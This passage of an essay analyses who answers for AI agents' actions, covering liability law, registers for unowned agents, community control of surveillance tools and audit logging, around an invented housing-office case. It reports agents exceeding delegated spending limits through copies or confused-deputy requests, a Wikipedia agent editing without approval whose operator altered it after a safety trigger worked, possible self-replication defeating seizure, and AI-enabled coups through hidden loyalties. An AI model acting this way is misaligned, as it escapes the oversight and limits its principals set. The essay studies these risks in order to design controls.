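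There is little sign in UK finance that personal accountability deters firms from adopting AI at all, which is another objection to it. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) reports that respondents to the regulators' 2022 consultation on AI thought existing structures, including the Senior Managers Regime, were sufficient to address its risks. Four years after the consultation, the Treasury Committee found significant adoption, particularly among insurers and international banks. Adoption might have been faster without the regime, and firms may be reluctant to tell a regulator that they dislike being accountable. But these responses are hard to reconcile with the idea that the regime deters most firms.

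Uncertainty about who is responsible may deter firms from using agents more than the risk of being held responsible does. Freshfields describes the review's warning that firms are likely to demand human confirmation at every step of a transaction if they cannot clearly allocate responsibility for losses caused by a third party's agent. That would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. If so, clearer rules on who is accountable would help adoption, even if that person is sometimes a senior manager.

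Supporters of personal accountability reply that company fines alone change little, because the people who make the decisions do not pay them. This is hard to test. Banks have paid enormous fines since 2008 and misconduct has continued, but nobody knows how much there would have been without the fines.

Older evidence addresses the effect of personal exposure more directly. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when bankers could lose personal wealth if their bank failed. New marital property laws protected some of the household's wealth, but only for couples who married after the change. Banks whose managers had this protection borrowed more relative to their capital, were more likely to break lending rules, and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. They found no evidence that the protection increased local investment,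 which counts against the claim that personal exposure discourages useful activity.

The comparison with AI is only approximate, because those bankers risked a large part of their household's wealth, whereas a senior manager today faces a penalty only if the regulator proves that she fell short. The more recent evidence is weaker. In a 2020 PRA evaluation, about 95% of surveyed firms said the Senior Managers Regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator.

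This evidence gives modest support to naming a senior officer as well as the organisation, and to basing the penalty on what that person did. The housing office has no financial regulator, but the city council could copy the most useful parts. A one-page statement could make the director answerable for what the agent may do, and another could make the head of IT answerable for checking the supplier's updates. A council committee would have the right to ask either of them what steps they had taken. The statements would need to mention updates explicitly, or the director and the head of IT could each assume that the other was checking them.

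## Actions that cross several organisations or have no known owner

The director and the head of IT can divide the housing office's work between them, but neither can give orders to another organisation's agent. Suppose, in a new version of the invented case, that the stranger's pay record came from another organisation. The benefits manager tells the office's agent to recheck every household's income. The agent, which the supplier built on a developer's model, asks a payroll company's agent what the family earns. The payroll agent finds a stranger with the same name and birth year as someone in the family and returns the stranger's income as "confirmed". The payroll company uses that word to mean that an employer has reported the figure, but the office's agent takes it as proof that the income belongs to the family and stops their payments.

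| Party | What it has authority over | Where its authority runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trains the model, and which uses its terms allow | It never sees the family and does not decide what the office uses the model for |
| Supplier | How the agent matches records and which tools it can use | It does not decide whether the agent may stop payments |
| Housing office | Whether the agent may stop payments, and when to switch it off | It cannot inspect the model or the payroll company's agent |
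| Benefits manager (the user) | The instruction to recheck incomes | She cannot change how either agent works |
| Payroll company | Which pay data its agent releases, and what its answers mean | It has no say in what the office does with an answer |

Nobody listed in the table had authority over what "confirmed" meant on both sides. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the August 2026 framework on agents that work across organisational boundaries, warns that agents can exchange data in an agreed format but interpret a field differently. It recommends that organisations define the important terms together beforehand.

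Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) extends this chain to the cloud provider that hosts the model. It also points out that open models, which anyone can download, make it harder to say who should pay. A developer that stops serving a model from its own computers still cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded.

Errors are also harder to undo when an action crosses organisations. The office can restart the family's payments on its own, but it cannot correct the payroll company's records or recall any details about the family that its agent sent with the question.

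### How authority should narrow

The framework recommends that each agent stay within the permissions of whoever delegated the work and pass on only the permissions that the next task requires. The office's agent can read tenants' files and stop payments. If it starts a helper agent to collect income figures, the helper should only be able to request earnings for the households on its list.

The payroll company's agent gets its authority to answer from the payroll company, not from the office that authorised the question. If the company had no right to release a record, the office's permission to ask for it does not give the company that right.

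Spending limits need an extra condition. Suppose an agent that may spend $1,000 creates 17 copies of itself and gives each a $100 limit. Every copy has less authority than its parent, but together they can spend $1,700. The parent has to divide its budget among them:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

Here B is the amount the parent may still spend, and each b is the limit it gives to one copy.

An agent can also get around the limits on its permissions by asking an agent with wider permissions to act for it. The helper cannot stop payments, but it could message the main agent to stop them. If the main agent assumes the request is legitimate, the helper has gained a power that nobody gave it. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. Under the framework, the main agent prevents this by checking, before every privileged action, that its own principal (the person or organisation it acts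 for) has authorised the action.

The timing of this check matters because permission can change during a task. In one of the framework's examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. The agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days. Meanwhile, someone at the company corrects the limit to $10,000. The purchasing agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can't cancel the deal by itself and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before the purchase would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have given the company time to withdraw.

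The framework also recommends that shutting down an agent shut down the agents it created, and that agents have time limits in case the shutdown signal fails. The housing office could do this for its own helper agents but not for the payroll company's agent. Its agreement with the company should therefore name someone there who can stop that agent and set how quickly they must respond. The framework collects such controls from existing research and practice but does not test them.

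### Who the law can hold liable

The company may have to pay for the servers even though its agent exceeded the new limit. Under agency law, an agent has apparent authority, and can bind its principal, if the principal's conduct led the other side to reasonably believe the agent could make the deal. Law and Koffee's *The Contract You Signed Before Your AI Agent Existed* explains that using an AI does not automatically change this, and that US statutes already let automated systems form contracts. *Agentic AI Part II*, from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, says the answer for a consumer's agent will likely depend on how the consumer set it up and on the disclosures and confirmations in its workflow, and that related questions about consent are unsettled.

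An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court is more likely to ask what the company behind it authorised. That company may be the vendor rather than the deployer. PYMNTS describes a discrimination case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. The court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday's tool acted as an agent of the employers, which would make Workday directly liable. The court did not find that Workday had discriminated.

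Agency law also assumes that principals can keep their agents loyal. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual methods, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. *AI agent agency* adds that trainers, hosts, providers and users all impose rules on an agent, so it cannot be loyal to just one of them. Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with principals in the background, but favours adapting the law over abandoning it.

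Contracts mostly determine which of the companies pays. Suppliers often use them to disclaim liability for their software's mistakes. Law and Koffee cites an analysis by the law firm Clifford Chance that found such terms typically leave the deployer liable even if it configured the agent correctly. The housing office may therefore have to compensate the family and be unable to recover the money from the supplier. The family have no contract with the supplier, the payroll company or the model developer.

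They could still sue any of those companies for negligence. In general they would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss. One traditional test, which the American judge Learned Hand expressed as a formula, finds a breach when a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a $20,000 identity check would have removed a 10% chance of $500,000 in wrongly stopped payments. The expected loss was $50,000, more than the cost of the check, so leaving it out looks negligent.

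Negligence law treats ignorance much as Thompson does, so the fact that nobody could have predicted a particular error is usually no defence. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. This answers part of Matthias's worry about machines that learn, at least for liability. Causation may be harder to prove. *Acting with AI* (2026) contrasts an AI that drafts an email for a user to read and decide whether to send with agents that create long, branching and partly hidden chains of causes.

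Under strict product liability, a producer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies this rule to AI systems from 9 December 2026, as the website Agent Liability notes. The directive covers harms such as injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. It would not cover the family's missing rent, though it might cover a medically recognised psychological injury.

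If several parties are liable, the family also needs to know how much each one owes. Suppose a court puts the family's loss at $30,000 and finds the office 50% at fault, the supplier 30% and the payroll company 20%, but the supplier is bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, the family receives $21,000. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the full $30,000 from the office. The office can then recover $6,000 from the payroll company, so it pays $24,000 in the end.

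Joint and several liability moves the risk of a bankrupt or missing party from the victim to the other wrongdoers. The EU directive uses it when several companies are liable for the same damage, while many US states restrict it. It seems well suited to chains of agents, because the companies, unlike the family, chose to work together. But it does not make anyone newly liable, so the family still have to win against at least one party.

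### The dispute about model developers

Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. Weil (2026) proposes three changes in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Liability has become a more important question because the White House prefers to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt whether US law covers rogue agents, and that Congress is drafting bills.

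The family would find it difficult to bring a claim against the developer. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over software because it is hard to say what standard of care a developer should meet. The think tank interface adds that an agent's unpredictability makes it hard to show that anyone could have prevented the harm. The developer could also point out that several other companies made decisions after it released the model.

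Ordinary law already has a good reason to hold developers liable. An article in Lawfare argues that the developer of an agent or system is usually the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Developers choose the training data, the design and the safeguards, and can spread the cost through their prices. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) also finds that AI fits traditional tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) better than people assume.

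This reply is stronger for suppliers than for model developers. The housing office's supplier could have made its agent check an address before accepting an income, probably at little cost. The model developer could hardly have fixed a misunderstanding about what a payroll company meant by "confirmed". If the model had instead ignored a clear instruction never to stop payments without a caseworker's approval, the developer would probably have been the party best able to prevent the harm, since neither the office nor the supplier can retrain the model. Liability should depend on which of these failures occurred, but the family may be unable to find out without the companies' records.

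The reply also concerns who ought to pay, while Rossini's argument is about gaps in the law. A court could accept that the developer was the least-cost avoider and still find that the family had not proved negligence. I think Rossini is right that a gap remains, but it is mostly in proof and remedies, since courts already have the doctrines needed to hold a developer liable.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This does not make a developer liable, because the family would still have to prove the rest of their case. Srinivasan (2026) says that the law assumes a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, and she wants policymakers to require ways of tracing actions before courts have to improvise. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan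 and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar argument from a Stanford white paper, that autonomy alone should not create a responsibility gap.

*Law at the Speed of AI* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents, claiming that OpenAI had developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. The case is still under way and could clarify what the law requires of developers. But it concerns dangerous capabilities and public statements about safety, so it may reveal little about a developer's responsibility for a model that another company built into a housing agent.

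Ramakrishnan warns that greater liability may also discourage developers of the most advanced models from investigating and disclosing new risks, because their findings could become evidence against them. He concludes that these developers also need regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or independent experts checking that they investigate risks properly. His warning is a good reason not to rely on lawsuits alone, but it does little to justify exempting developers from them.

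### When nobody can find the owner

All of these doctrines need a defendant. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. The owner's heirs may have inherited the agent without knowing it exists. In other cases, a living owner may hide behind a chain of companies, or the agent may consist of open-source code from so many contributors that nobody can say who launched it.

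It can already be hard to tell who is behind an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or about 88 agents per person. The other agents may also have had owners, since one person can run thousands, but someone harmed by one of them would not have known whom to sue.

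Three proposals address this problem: registering a responsible person for each agent, making the agent a legal person with assets, and giving it a special kind of company. A useful test is how each would deal with an owner who wants to escape responsibility. Suppose a man runs an agent that rents out flats and earns him $10,000 a year. Each year it has a 10% chance of causing $300,000 of harm, for example by taking deposits for flats that do not exist, and no amount of care would reduce that chance. The expected harm is $30,000 a year, three times what he earns, so the agent should not be running.

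### Registering a responsible person

The simplest proposal is a public register that links every agent to a legally responsible person. If that person registers honestly, anyone the agent harms can find them and claim against everything they own. The responsible person would probably then shut the agent down.

If he doesn't register, the scheme depends on others refusing to deal with his agent. Banks would have to deny it an account, and rental sites would have to reject its listings. He could also pay a student $200 to register as the owner. The student's identity documents would be genuine, so checking them would not expose the arrangement. The registrar would need to find out who receives the agent's earnings and who can change its instructions.

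If an agent's registered owner dies, the victims at least know whose estate they can claim against. The register should also require the owner to name a successor, and the registration should expire if nobody renews it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would add automatic checks to such a register. It would attach machine-readable legal terms to each registered agent and check the agent's actions against them as it acts. Such a check could have blocked the server deal by applying the purchasing agent's corrected $10,000 limit. The architecture also provides for revoking an agent's authority, which would be useful after an owner's death. But the paper lists participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and the man has good reason to stay outside. The paper also leaves empirical validation as an open question.

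### Making the agent a legal person

Leibo and colleagues suggest that some agents could have legal duties of their own. They draw on maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is far away or hard to identify. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an agent could be sued without having the right to vote. A court could seize the agent's money or order its software "arrested".

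This works best when the owner really is dead or unknown, because the victims do not need to find anyone. It does less to deter the man with the rental agent. If he withdraws its earnings every week and leaves only $5,000 in its account, a victim who wins a $300,000 judgment can collect no more than $5,000. His expected loss is $500 a year, so he keeps running the agent.

The law could fix this by requiring the agent to hold $300,000 or carry insurance for that amount. An insurer that understood the risk would charge at least $30,000 a year, and the man would give up. Such a requirement matters more than whether the law calls the agent a person.

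Arresting software is also harder than arresting a ship, because software can have copies elsewhere. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an October 2026 report by Anthropic that AI models may be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre. A court might seize one copy while another kept operating. Freezing the agent's bank account would probably be more effective.

### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. An A-corp can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public register lists its owners, and a change of owner takes effect only once it is in the register.

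Every action by an A-corp carries a digital signature. An AI manager holds the main signing key and gives other AIs more limited ones, such as permission to spend up to $100. The register can publish these limits so that a seller can check them before agreeing to a deal. The law would treat anything done under an A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act, even if one of its AIs acted without authority. But a signature shows only that the A-corp authorised the action, not that a human approved it, because the human owner may never have heard of it.

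An A-corp's owner would normally have limited liability, so he could lose only what he had put into it. Courts could hold him personally liable if he had given it too little money, mixed its money with his own, used it to hide fraud or ordered the wrongdoing himself. *How to Count AIs* argues that making owners pay for harm they had no practical way to prevent would not deter anyone.

The rental agent is a counterexample. The man cannot make it safer, but he can decide not to run it, and full liability would give him a reason to do so. If his liability were limited to the $5,000 in the A-corp, he would be in the same position as under legal personhood. A court might later decide that $5,000 was too little, but his victims would first have to sue him, and he might have moved abroad by then. An A-corp that could harm strangers should therefore have to carry insurance from the start.

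| Proposal | The owner dies | The owner uses a front | The owner never registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Victims can claim against his estate | Victims find the front, who may have no money | It fails unless others refuse to deal with the agent |
| Legal personhood with assets | Victims can claim the agent's assets | Victims can still claim the agent's assets | Victims get nothing unless a court can find assets to seize |
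| A-corp | The A-corp continues, and his heirs inherit it | Victims can claim its assets, and a court may look behind the front | It fails unless others refuse to deal with the agent |

An A-corp with compulsory insurance works best, because victims can collect even if the owner has disappeared. It still depends on banks and other businesses rejecting unregistered agents. *How to Count AIs* acknowledges that some businesses would rather not check, and suggests that any that fail to verify an agent could share liability for the harm it causes. A victim of the rental agent could then sue the site that carried its listings.

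Strict checks could also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Some tenants may use a free AI assistant to deal with the housing office and might not know how to register it. *How to Count AIs* allows for a lighter version that applies only in high-risk areas. The office could let any agent ask about opening hours, but require a registered agent, or a call from the tenant, before changing the bank account that receives a family's rent assistance.

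## Communities and the public as holders of authority

The tenants who might have to register their AI assistants have had no say in any of these arrangements. Neither have the city's other residents, although the housing office acts in their name. Giving a community a say could mean any of three things:

- **Permission.** Residents, or a body acting for them, decide whether the agent may stop payments.
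- **Forum.** The director has to explain a wrong stop to residents, who can question her and impose consequences.
- **Consultation.** The office asks residents what they think and then decides for itself.

A community can have more than one of these roles. It helps to tell members which ones they have, because a tenant who has attended three workshops may think she has a veto when her role is only to advise.

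### Data that belong to a people

Indigenous peoples make one of the strongest claims to the first role. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) sets out four principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. According to the Alliance, an international group drafted them at a workshop in Botswana in November 2018, in response to the open data movement, which promotes sharing but, in the group's view, ignores differences in power.

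Under "authority to control", Indigenous peoples have both collective and individual rights to free, prior and informed consent when others collect or use their data. The collective right matters because information about one person often reveals something about others. If a member of a small community lets a health agent analyse her genes, the results might reveal her relatives' risk of a disease, and she cannot consent on their behalf.

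The principles also give a people the right to write its own rules for access to its data. This includes data that governments collect about the people, so the right would extend to any such records that a government's AI agent reads. Anyone using the data must give the people openly available evidence of the benefits, which makes the people a forum too.

However, the principles include no penalty for violations and no rule for who decides when a people's leaders and members disagree. They state rights but depend on someone with power over the data to honour them. Many Indigenous peoples at least have a government that can give or refuse consent, while the housing office's tenants have no equivalent body.

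### City votes on police surveillance

US cities offer more experience of permission in practice. In 2016 campaigners began promoting local laws called Community Control Over Police Surveillance. When St. Louis passed one by 13 votes to 2, the ACLU of Missouri, a civil liberties group, counted it as the 24th city to do so. Under these laws the city council votes in public, although the name suggests a referendum. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)* describes the aim as getting "community buy-in", which is weaker than the control promised in the laws' name.

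In *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, the law professor Vincent Southerland describes the model bill behind these laws. It requires police to publish a report on a technology's likely effects and a binding policy on its use. The council may approve the technology only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the proposal safeguards civil liberties, and no group suffers a disproportionate effect. Each year the police report on how they used the technology, residents can question them at a hearing, and the council can end its use. People can sue over violations. The council therefore grants permission and acts as a forum, while a separate committee of residents only advises.

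Southerland studied four cities that have such advisory bodies, using interviews and public records. In Seattle, the law revealed that the transport department was tracking cars and people through their WiFi signals. It also gave investigators a rule to apply when a detective used facial recognition software without permission. The detective received a reprimand, and campaigners later won a county-wide ban on government use of the technology. In Oakland, the advisory commission began reviewing licence plate readers in March 2019 and was still reviewing them in early 2021.

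Southerland found little evidence that these laws had been central to stopping surveillance technologies, apart from bans on particular ones. He wants to abolish police surveillance, so he is unlikely to count a well-regulated camera as a success. Someone who only wants better rules could judge the same record more favourably.

Councils can vote to withdraw permission as well as grant it. In November 2025, San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board advised the council in its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) to stop using plate readers until the police corrected their annual report. The board also said that the police and their supplier, Flock, were not complying with the city's surveillance law. In December, the council considered 54 surveillance policies. It approved 52 of them unanimously and the plate readers by 5 votes to 3, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license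 plate reader technology* (2025). The votes followed nearly six hours of comment and discussion, an average of less than seven minutes per policy.

The council attached a condition to its approval, agreeing to reconsider the system's funding, about $2 million a year, after a required annual review (Axios, *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use*, 2025). In October 2026 a councilmember announced that he wanted to end the contract, which created a majority against it (McWhinney, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*, 2026). The council dropped the cameras on 16 November (McWhinney, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*, 2026), eleven months after approving their continued use.

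Santa Cruz leaders voted 6 to 1 in January 2026 to end the city's contract with Flock. Santa Cruz Local's *Santa Cruz leaders vote to terminate contract with Flock* (2026) links the decision to reports that outside agencies had accessed the city's data for federal law enforcement, including immigration authorities.

Plate readers collect and match data but do not plan and act as AI agents do. However, cities are beginning to apply similar rules to AI more generally. *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance* (Leh, 2026) reports that the Texas city tightened its oversight of AI, surveillance tools and data sharing in October 2026, after cancelling a Flock contract.

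### Wikipedia and the uninvited agent

The clearest case of a community deciding on an AI agent comes from Wikipedia. Its volunteer editors have long had rules for bots, the simpler programs that make automated edits. Under the bot policy as it stood in 2024, a Bot Approvals Group, whose members the community approves, must permit each task, usually after a short trial. A bot's operator must be easy to identify and repair any damage it causes. Small fixes to a bot don't need new permission, but new tasks usually do. Any administrator can immediately block an account that runs automated tasks without approval.

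In March 2026, an account named TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated, and the account admitted to being an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude. The agent wrote on its user page, "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content", but an agent cannot take responsibility in any sense that would satisfy those holding it to account. An editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor then blocked it.

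The block did not settle who was accountable. The agent later volunteered its operator's name, but editors could not verify it. When an editor tried the string of characters again, it no longer worked, and there was evidence that the operator had changed the code in between. The agent then accused the editors of harassment. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) names a technology executive as the operator and attributes the block to the lack of approval.

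So the community could stop the agent without finding its operator, because it controlled the place where the agent acted. The editors could not have made the operator compensate anyone, but a few bad articles are easy to undo. Stopping an agent is not enough for a family that has lost its flat, because the family also needs someone to compensate it.

Later that month, Wikipedia's editors also changed their general rules, adopting a guideline against AI-generated text in articles after a discussion among more than 40 editors (Adair, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026). Editors of the German edition had already voted 208 to 108 for a wider ban that also covers discussion pages. This put the German edition at odds with other language editions and the Wikimedia Foundation, which favour a less restrictive approach (The Decoder, *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated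 content*, 2026).

Wikipedia's editors governed an agent that they had not asked for. No residents, or council representing them, seem to have voted yet on a particular AI agent that a public body wanted to use on them.

### Whether the person in command has a right to be

Most schemes for naming an authority require only that a human control the agent. A secret police force could easily meet that requirement, since an officer would approve each arrest and the force might keep excellent records.

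Nguyen (2026), in *Who May Command?*, argues that human command over an AI agent is legitimate only if it meets two conditions. First, an identifiable human authority must have knowingly granted the agent a limited mandate, and must be able to see how the agent uses it and revoke it at once. The authority must authorise the agent again if its tools, data, objective, setting or autonomy change. Second, the human's own mandate must come from the people governed, who can see how it is used and take it back. Rights, appeals and independent review must also constrain the human's mandate. Nguyen argues that legality alone is not enough, because autocracies also have laws and courts.

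If the first condition fails, the result may be a rogue agent. If only the second fails, the result is what Nguyen calls "obedient tyranny", in which every system works as intended.

The two conditions can conflict, because an authority that can log every consequential action and stop any agent has the tools a tyrant would want. Nguyen would keep the monitoring system open to legal challenge and independent checks, and never let one body control all of it. He has an interest in this conclusion because he designed the AIWS Trust Order, the institution he proposes for part of this work, but the problem exists whoever does the checking.

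The second condition is harder to apply to companies. The head of lending at a bank has no mandate from borrowers, and nobody expects them to elect her. Nearly every commercial agent fails the condition if "governed" includes customers, but excluding them would let a bank do great harm without needing a mandate from the people it harms. I think the condition works best for public bodies and for companies that people cannot realistically avoid. The essay is an argument about legitimacy, and Nguyen does not offer evidence that agents under such command do less harm.

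### One person commanding many agents

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe an extreme version of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other staff, who could refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a leader may no longer need them. The report identifies three routes to a coup. Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others later use. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities, such as hacking or military planning.

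Suppose a mayor wants the housing office to stop assistance in a district that voted against him. If he needs all 20 caseworkers, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing or reporting him, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will. If he needs only the director, who can instruct the AI agent to stop the payments, the chance falls to 10%. A rule that traces every stopped payment to a named person would still identify the director, but it would not replace the check that the caseworkers provided.

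Their proposed safeguards include rules against using AI to help with coups, and systems that refuse such help even when a head of state or company executive asks for it. They also call for audits for hidden loyalties, strong security to prevent tampering, and giving several parties access to advanced capabilities so they can check one another. Requiring more than one person to approve a dangerous instruction is a similar safeguard.

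The argument is a forecast, because it depends on AI systems becoming able to replace most of the people whose cooperation a coup needs. The safeguards also shift some power to whoever trains a model to refuse illegitimate orders, since they influence what counts as legitimate. Sharing access widely gives more people the chance to misuse the system. Even so, the housing office could easily restore some of the lost check by requiring the agent to alert the city auditor and the tenants' association, as well as the director, to any sudden rise in stopped payments.

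### Which role each proposal gives

Walther's M4-Matrix largely leaves out these communities. Its micro level covers whether individuals built and used a tool responsibly, and its meso level covers whether their organisation gave them proper guardrails and incentives. The macro level covers national laws, and the meta level covers whether global norms stop countries competing to have the weakest rules. Citizens appear at the macro level, where regulators should reflect their values, as gathered from votes, memoranda or even social media.

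That is mostly consultation. The matrix is useful for dealing with a model developer in another country, whom a city council can hardly summon. But it has no place for a tenants' association, and no level has the final word when the levels disagree.

| Proposal or rule | Permission | Forum | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE principles | A people, as well as its individual members | A people is owed evidence, but there is no set penalty | Not enough on its own |
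| Model surveillance law | The elected council | The council, at least once a year | Residents and an advisory committee |
| Wikipedia's bot rules | A group the community approves | Editors, who can question operators and block bots | Anyone commenting on a request |
| Nguyen | The people governed, who can withdraw the commander's mandate | Courts, reviewers and other public institutions | Not enough on its own |
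| M4-Matrix | None | Regulators and courts, on citizens' behalf | Citizens, through votes and other channels |

### Who belongs and who speaks

The model surveillance law leaves both "community" and "control" undefined. Southerland takes the community to be the people police have disproportionately watched, which would exclude many voters. For the housing office, the community could be either the tenants who receive assistance or all the city's residents. Suppose 3,000 of the city's 150,000 adults receive assistance. They make up at most 2% of the electorate, and less if some are not citizens, so the other 98% could save money by accepting errors that will never affect them. Letting recipients decide everything would create the opposite problem, because other people pay most of the cost.

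The city could divide the decision between residents as a whole and the people who receive assistance. Residents, through the council, would set the assistance budget. A panel of recipients would have to agree before an agent could stop anyone's payments, but it could not raise its members' own assistance.

Someone then has to speak for the recipients. The digital rights group EFF says Oakland's commission consists of volunteer residents with a demonstrated interest in privacy. Such people are willing to read a long report on cameras, but they probably worry about privacy more than their neighbours do. In San Francisco, by contrast, Southerland found that nearly all eight board members were city officials, with one from the public. Public meetings over-represent people with free evenings and strong opinions. The housing office could draw panel members at random from its list of recipients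 and pay them for their time, which would bring in people who would never volunteer.

### When the community is wrong

If a panel of residents grants permission, it becomes an actor in Bovens's sense and should answer for its decision. But punishing it is awkward, because a community cannot resign and residents would pay any fine imposed on the city.

Individual members can still explain their votes. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026) records how each commissioner voted on whether a technology's benefits outweigh its costs and whether it safeguards civil liberties. A panel member who ignored clear warnings could lose the seat. Volunteers should not have to pay damages, because few would then serve. Voters can remove elected councillors but may never punish one for harming an unpopular minority, so the family needs a right of appeal that no vote can remove.

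Communities that act as forums often cannot punish anyone. Southerland cites a 2014 study of the 50 largest US police departments that found only six civilian review boards had any power to discipline officers.

### When the community and the organisation disagree

In Oakland, the city council overruled a community commission that can only advise. In October 2025 the commission voted 4 to 2 against a plan for Flock cameras. A council committee then tied 2 to 2, but the plan went to the full council, which approved it 7 to 1, according to Local News Matters. The two-year contract covers 290 license plate readers. In response to the objections, the council added five independent audits and stronger limits on sharing data. It had also heard from 145 members of the public, including some business owners who wanted the cameras, so it is unclear whether the commission spoke for most residents.

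The rules should specify what happens if nobody agrees. Under the model surveillance law, police must stop using an existing technology if the council has not approved it within 180 days of receiving their documents. Because silence counts as refusal, the police have a reason to supply good documents early. The housing office could apply the same default to stopping payments, but not to emergency grants.

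A council can also change the rules that bind it. San Diego passed its surveillance law after residents discovered that smart streetlights were monitoring them, but the council later cut many of the law's transparency provisions, as EFF reports. A city that wants its tenants' panel to last could require the panel's consent, or a two-thirds council vote, to reduce the panel's powers.

### Slow deliberation and fast agents

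A panel that meets monthly cannot approve every action of an agent that takes 20,000 actions between meetings, but it can set a standing mandate and name an officer to carry it out. Wikipedia's bot rules already work this way. The approvals group can deliberate slowly about whether to permit a task, while any administrator can quickly block a misbehaving bot.

For the housing office, the panel and council might agree that the agent may send reminders and approve grants of up to $2,000. It could stop a family's payments only after the family has had two weeks to reply, and could do this to no more than 20 households a week. The panel and council would name the director as the responsible officer, and the mandate would expire after a year.

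The director could narrow the agent's mandate or suspend the agent on her own, and would report doing so afterwards. Only the panel and council could widen the mandate. This lets the director act quickly when speed prevents harm, and leaves decisions that create new dangers to those slower bodies. Caseworkers would need to be able to take over the agent's grants while it was suspended.

The hardest part is deciding which changes count as widening. Nguyen's rule that any change of tools, data or objective needs fresh authorisation could, if read strictly, require the panel to meet again every few days. Wikipedia's distinction between small fixes and new tasks is more practical, though a small fix to the matching rule might affect more families than a new type of reminder. The panel could instead base the test on results. If an update would change the decision in more than, say, one in 200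 past cases, the director would have to bring it to the panel before using it.

The director would answer to the panel for staying within the mandate and for suspending the agent when warning signs appeared. The panel and council would answer for the limits, including a cap of 20 households a week if that proved far too high.

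## Recording who authorised an action

Suppose the city adopts a mandate like this, and the agent still stops the wrong family's payments. The council committee asks who authorised the stop, and the housing office produces a line from its access log (the line is invented):

`2026-11-16 10:41:07 account=housing-agent household=48213 assistance=STOPPED result=OK`

The log shows which account changed the record and when. It does not show whether a caseworker approved the stop, what she saw if she did, or whether the mandate in force that day allowed it. The office's technical staff may also be able to edit the log, so the committee would have to trust the organisation it is questioning. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) write in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events but do not consistently represent delegation,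 the user's intent or changes in authorisation.

A better record would tie one person to one exact action, and nobody could alter it unnoticed. Several 2026 proposals try to do this with hashes and digital signatures.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. Even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different digest. For example, the digest of "1" begins 6b86b273, and that of "2" begins d4735e3a.

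A digest shows whether a text has changed, but it does not identify anyone, because anybody can compute it. A digital signature links the digest to a person. The caseworker's device holds a secret number, her private key, and she gives out a matching public key. The device uses the private key to sign a particular digest. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can make one. Unlike a handwritten signature, a digital signature cannot be reused on a different text, because the check would fail.

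### Four questions about one action

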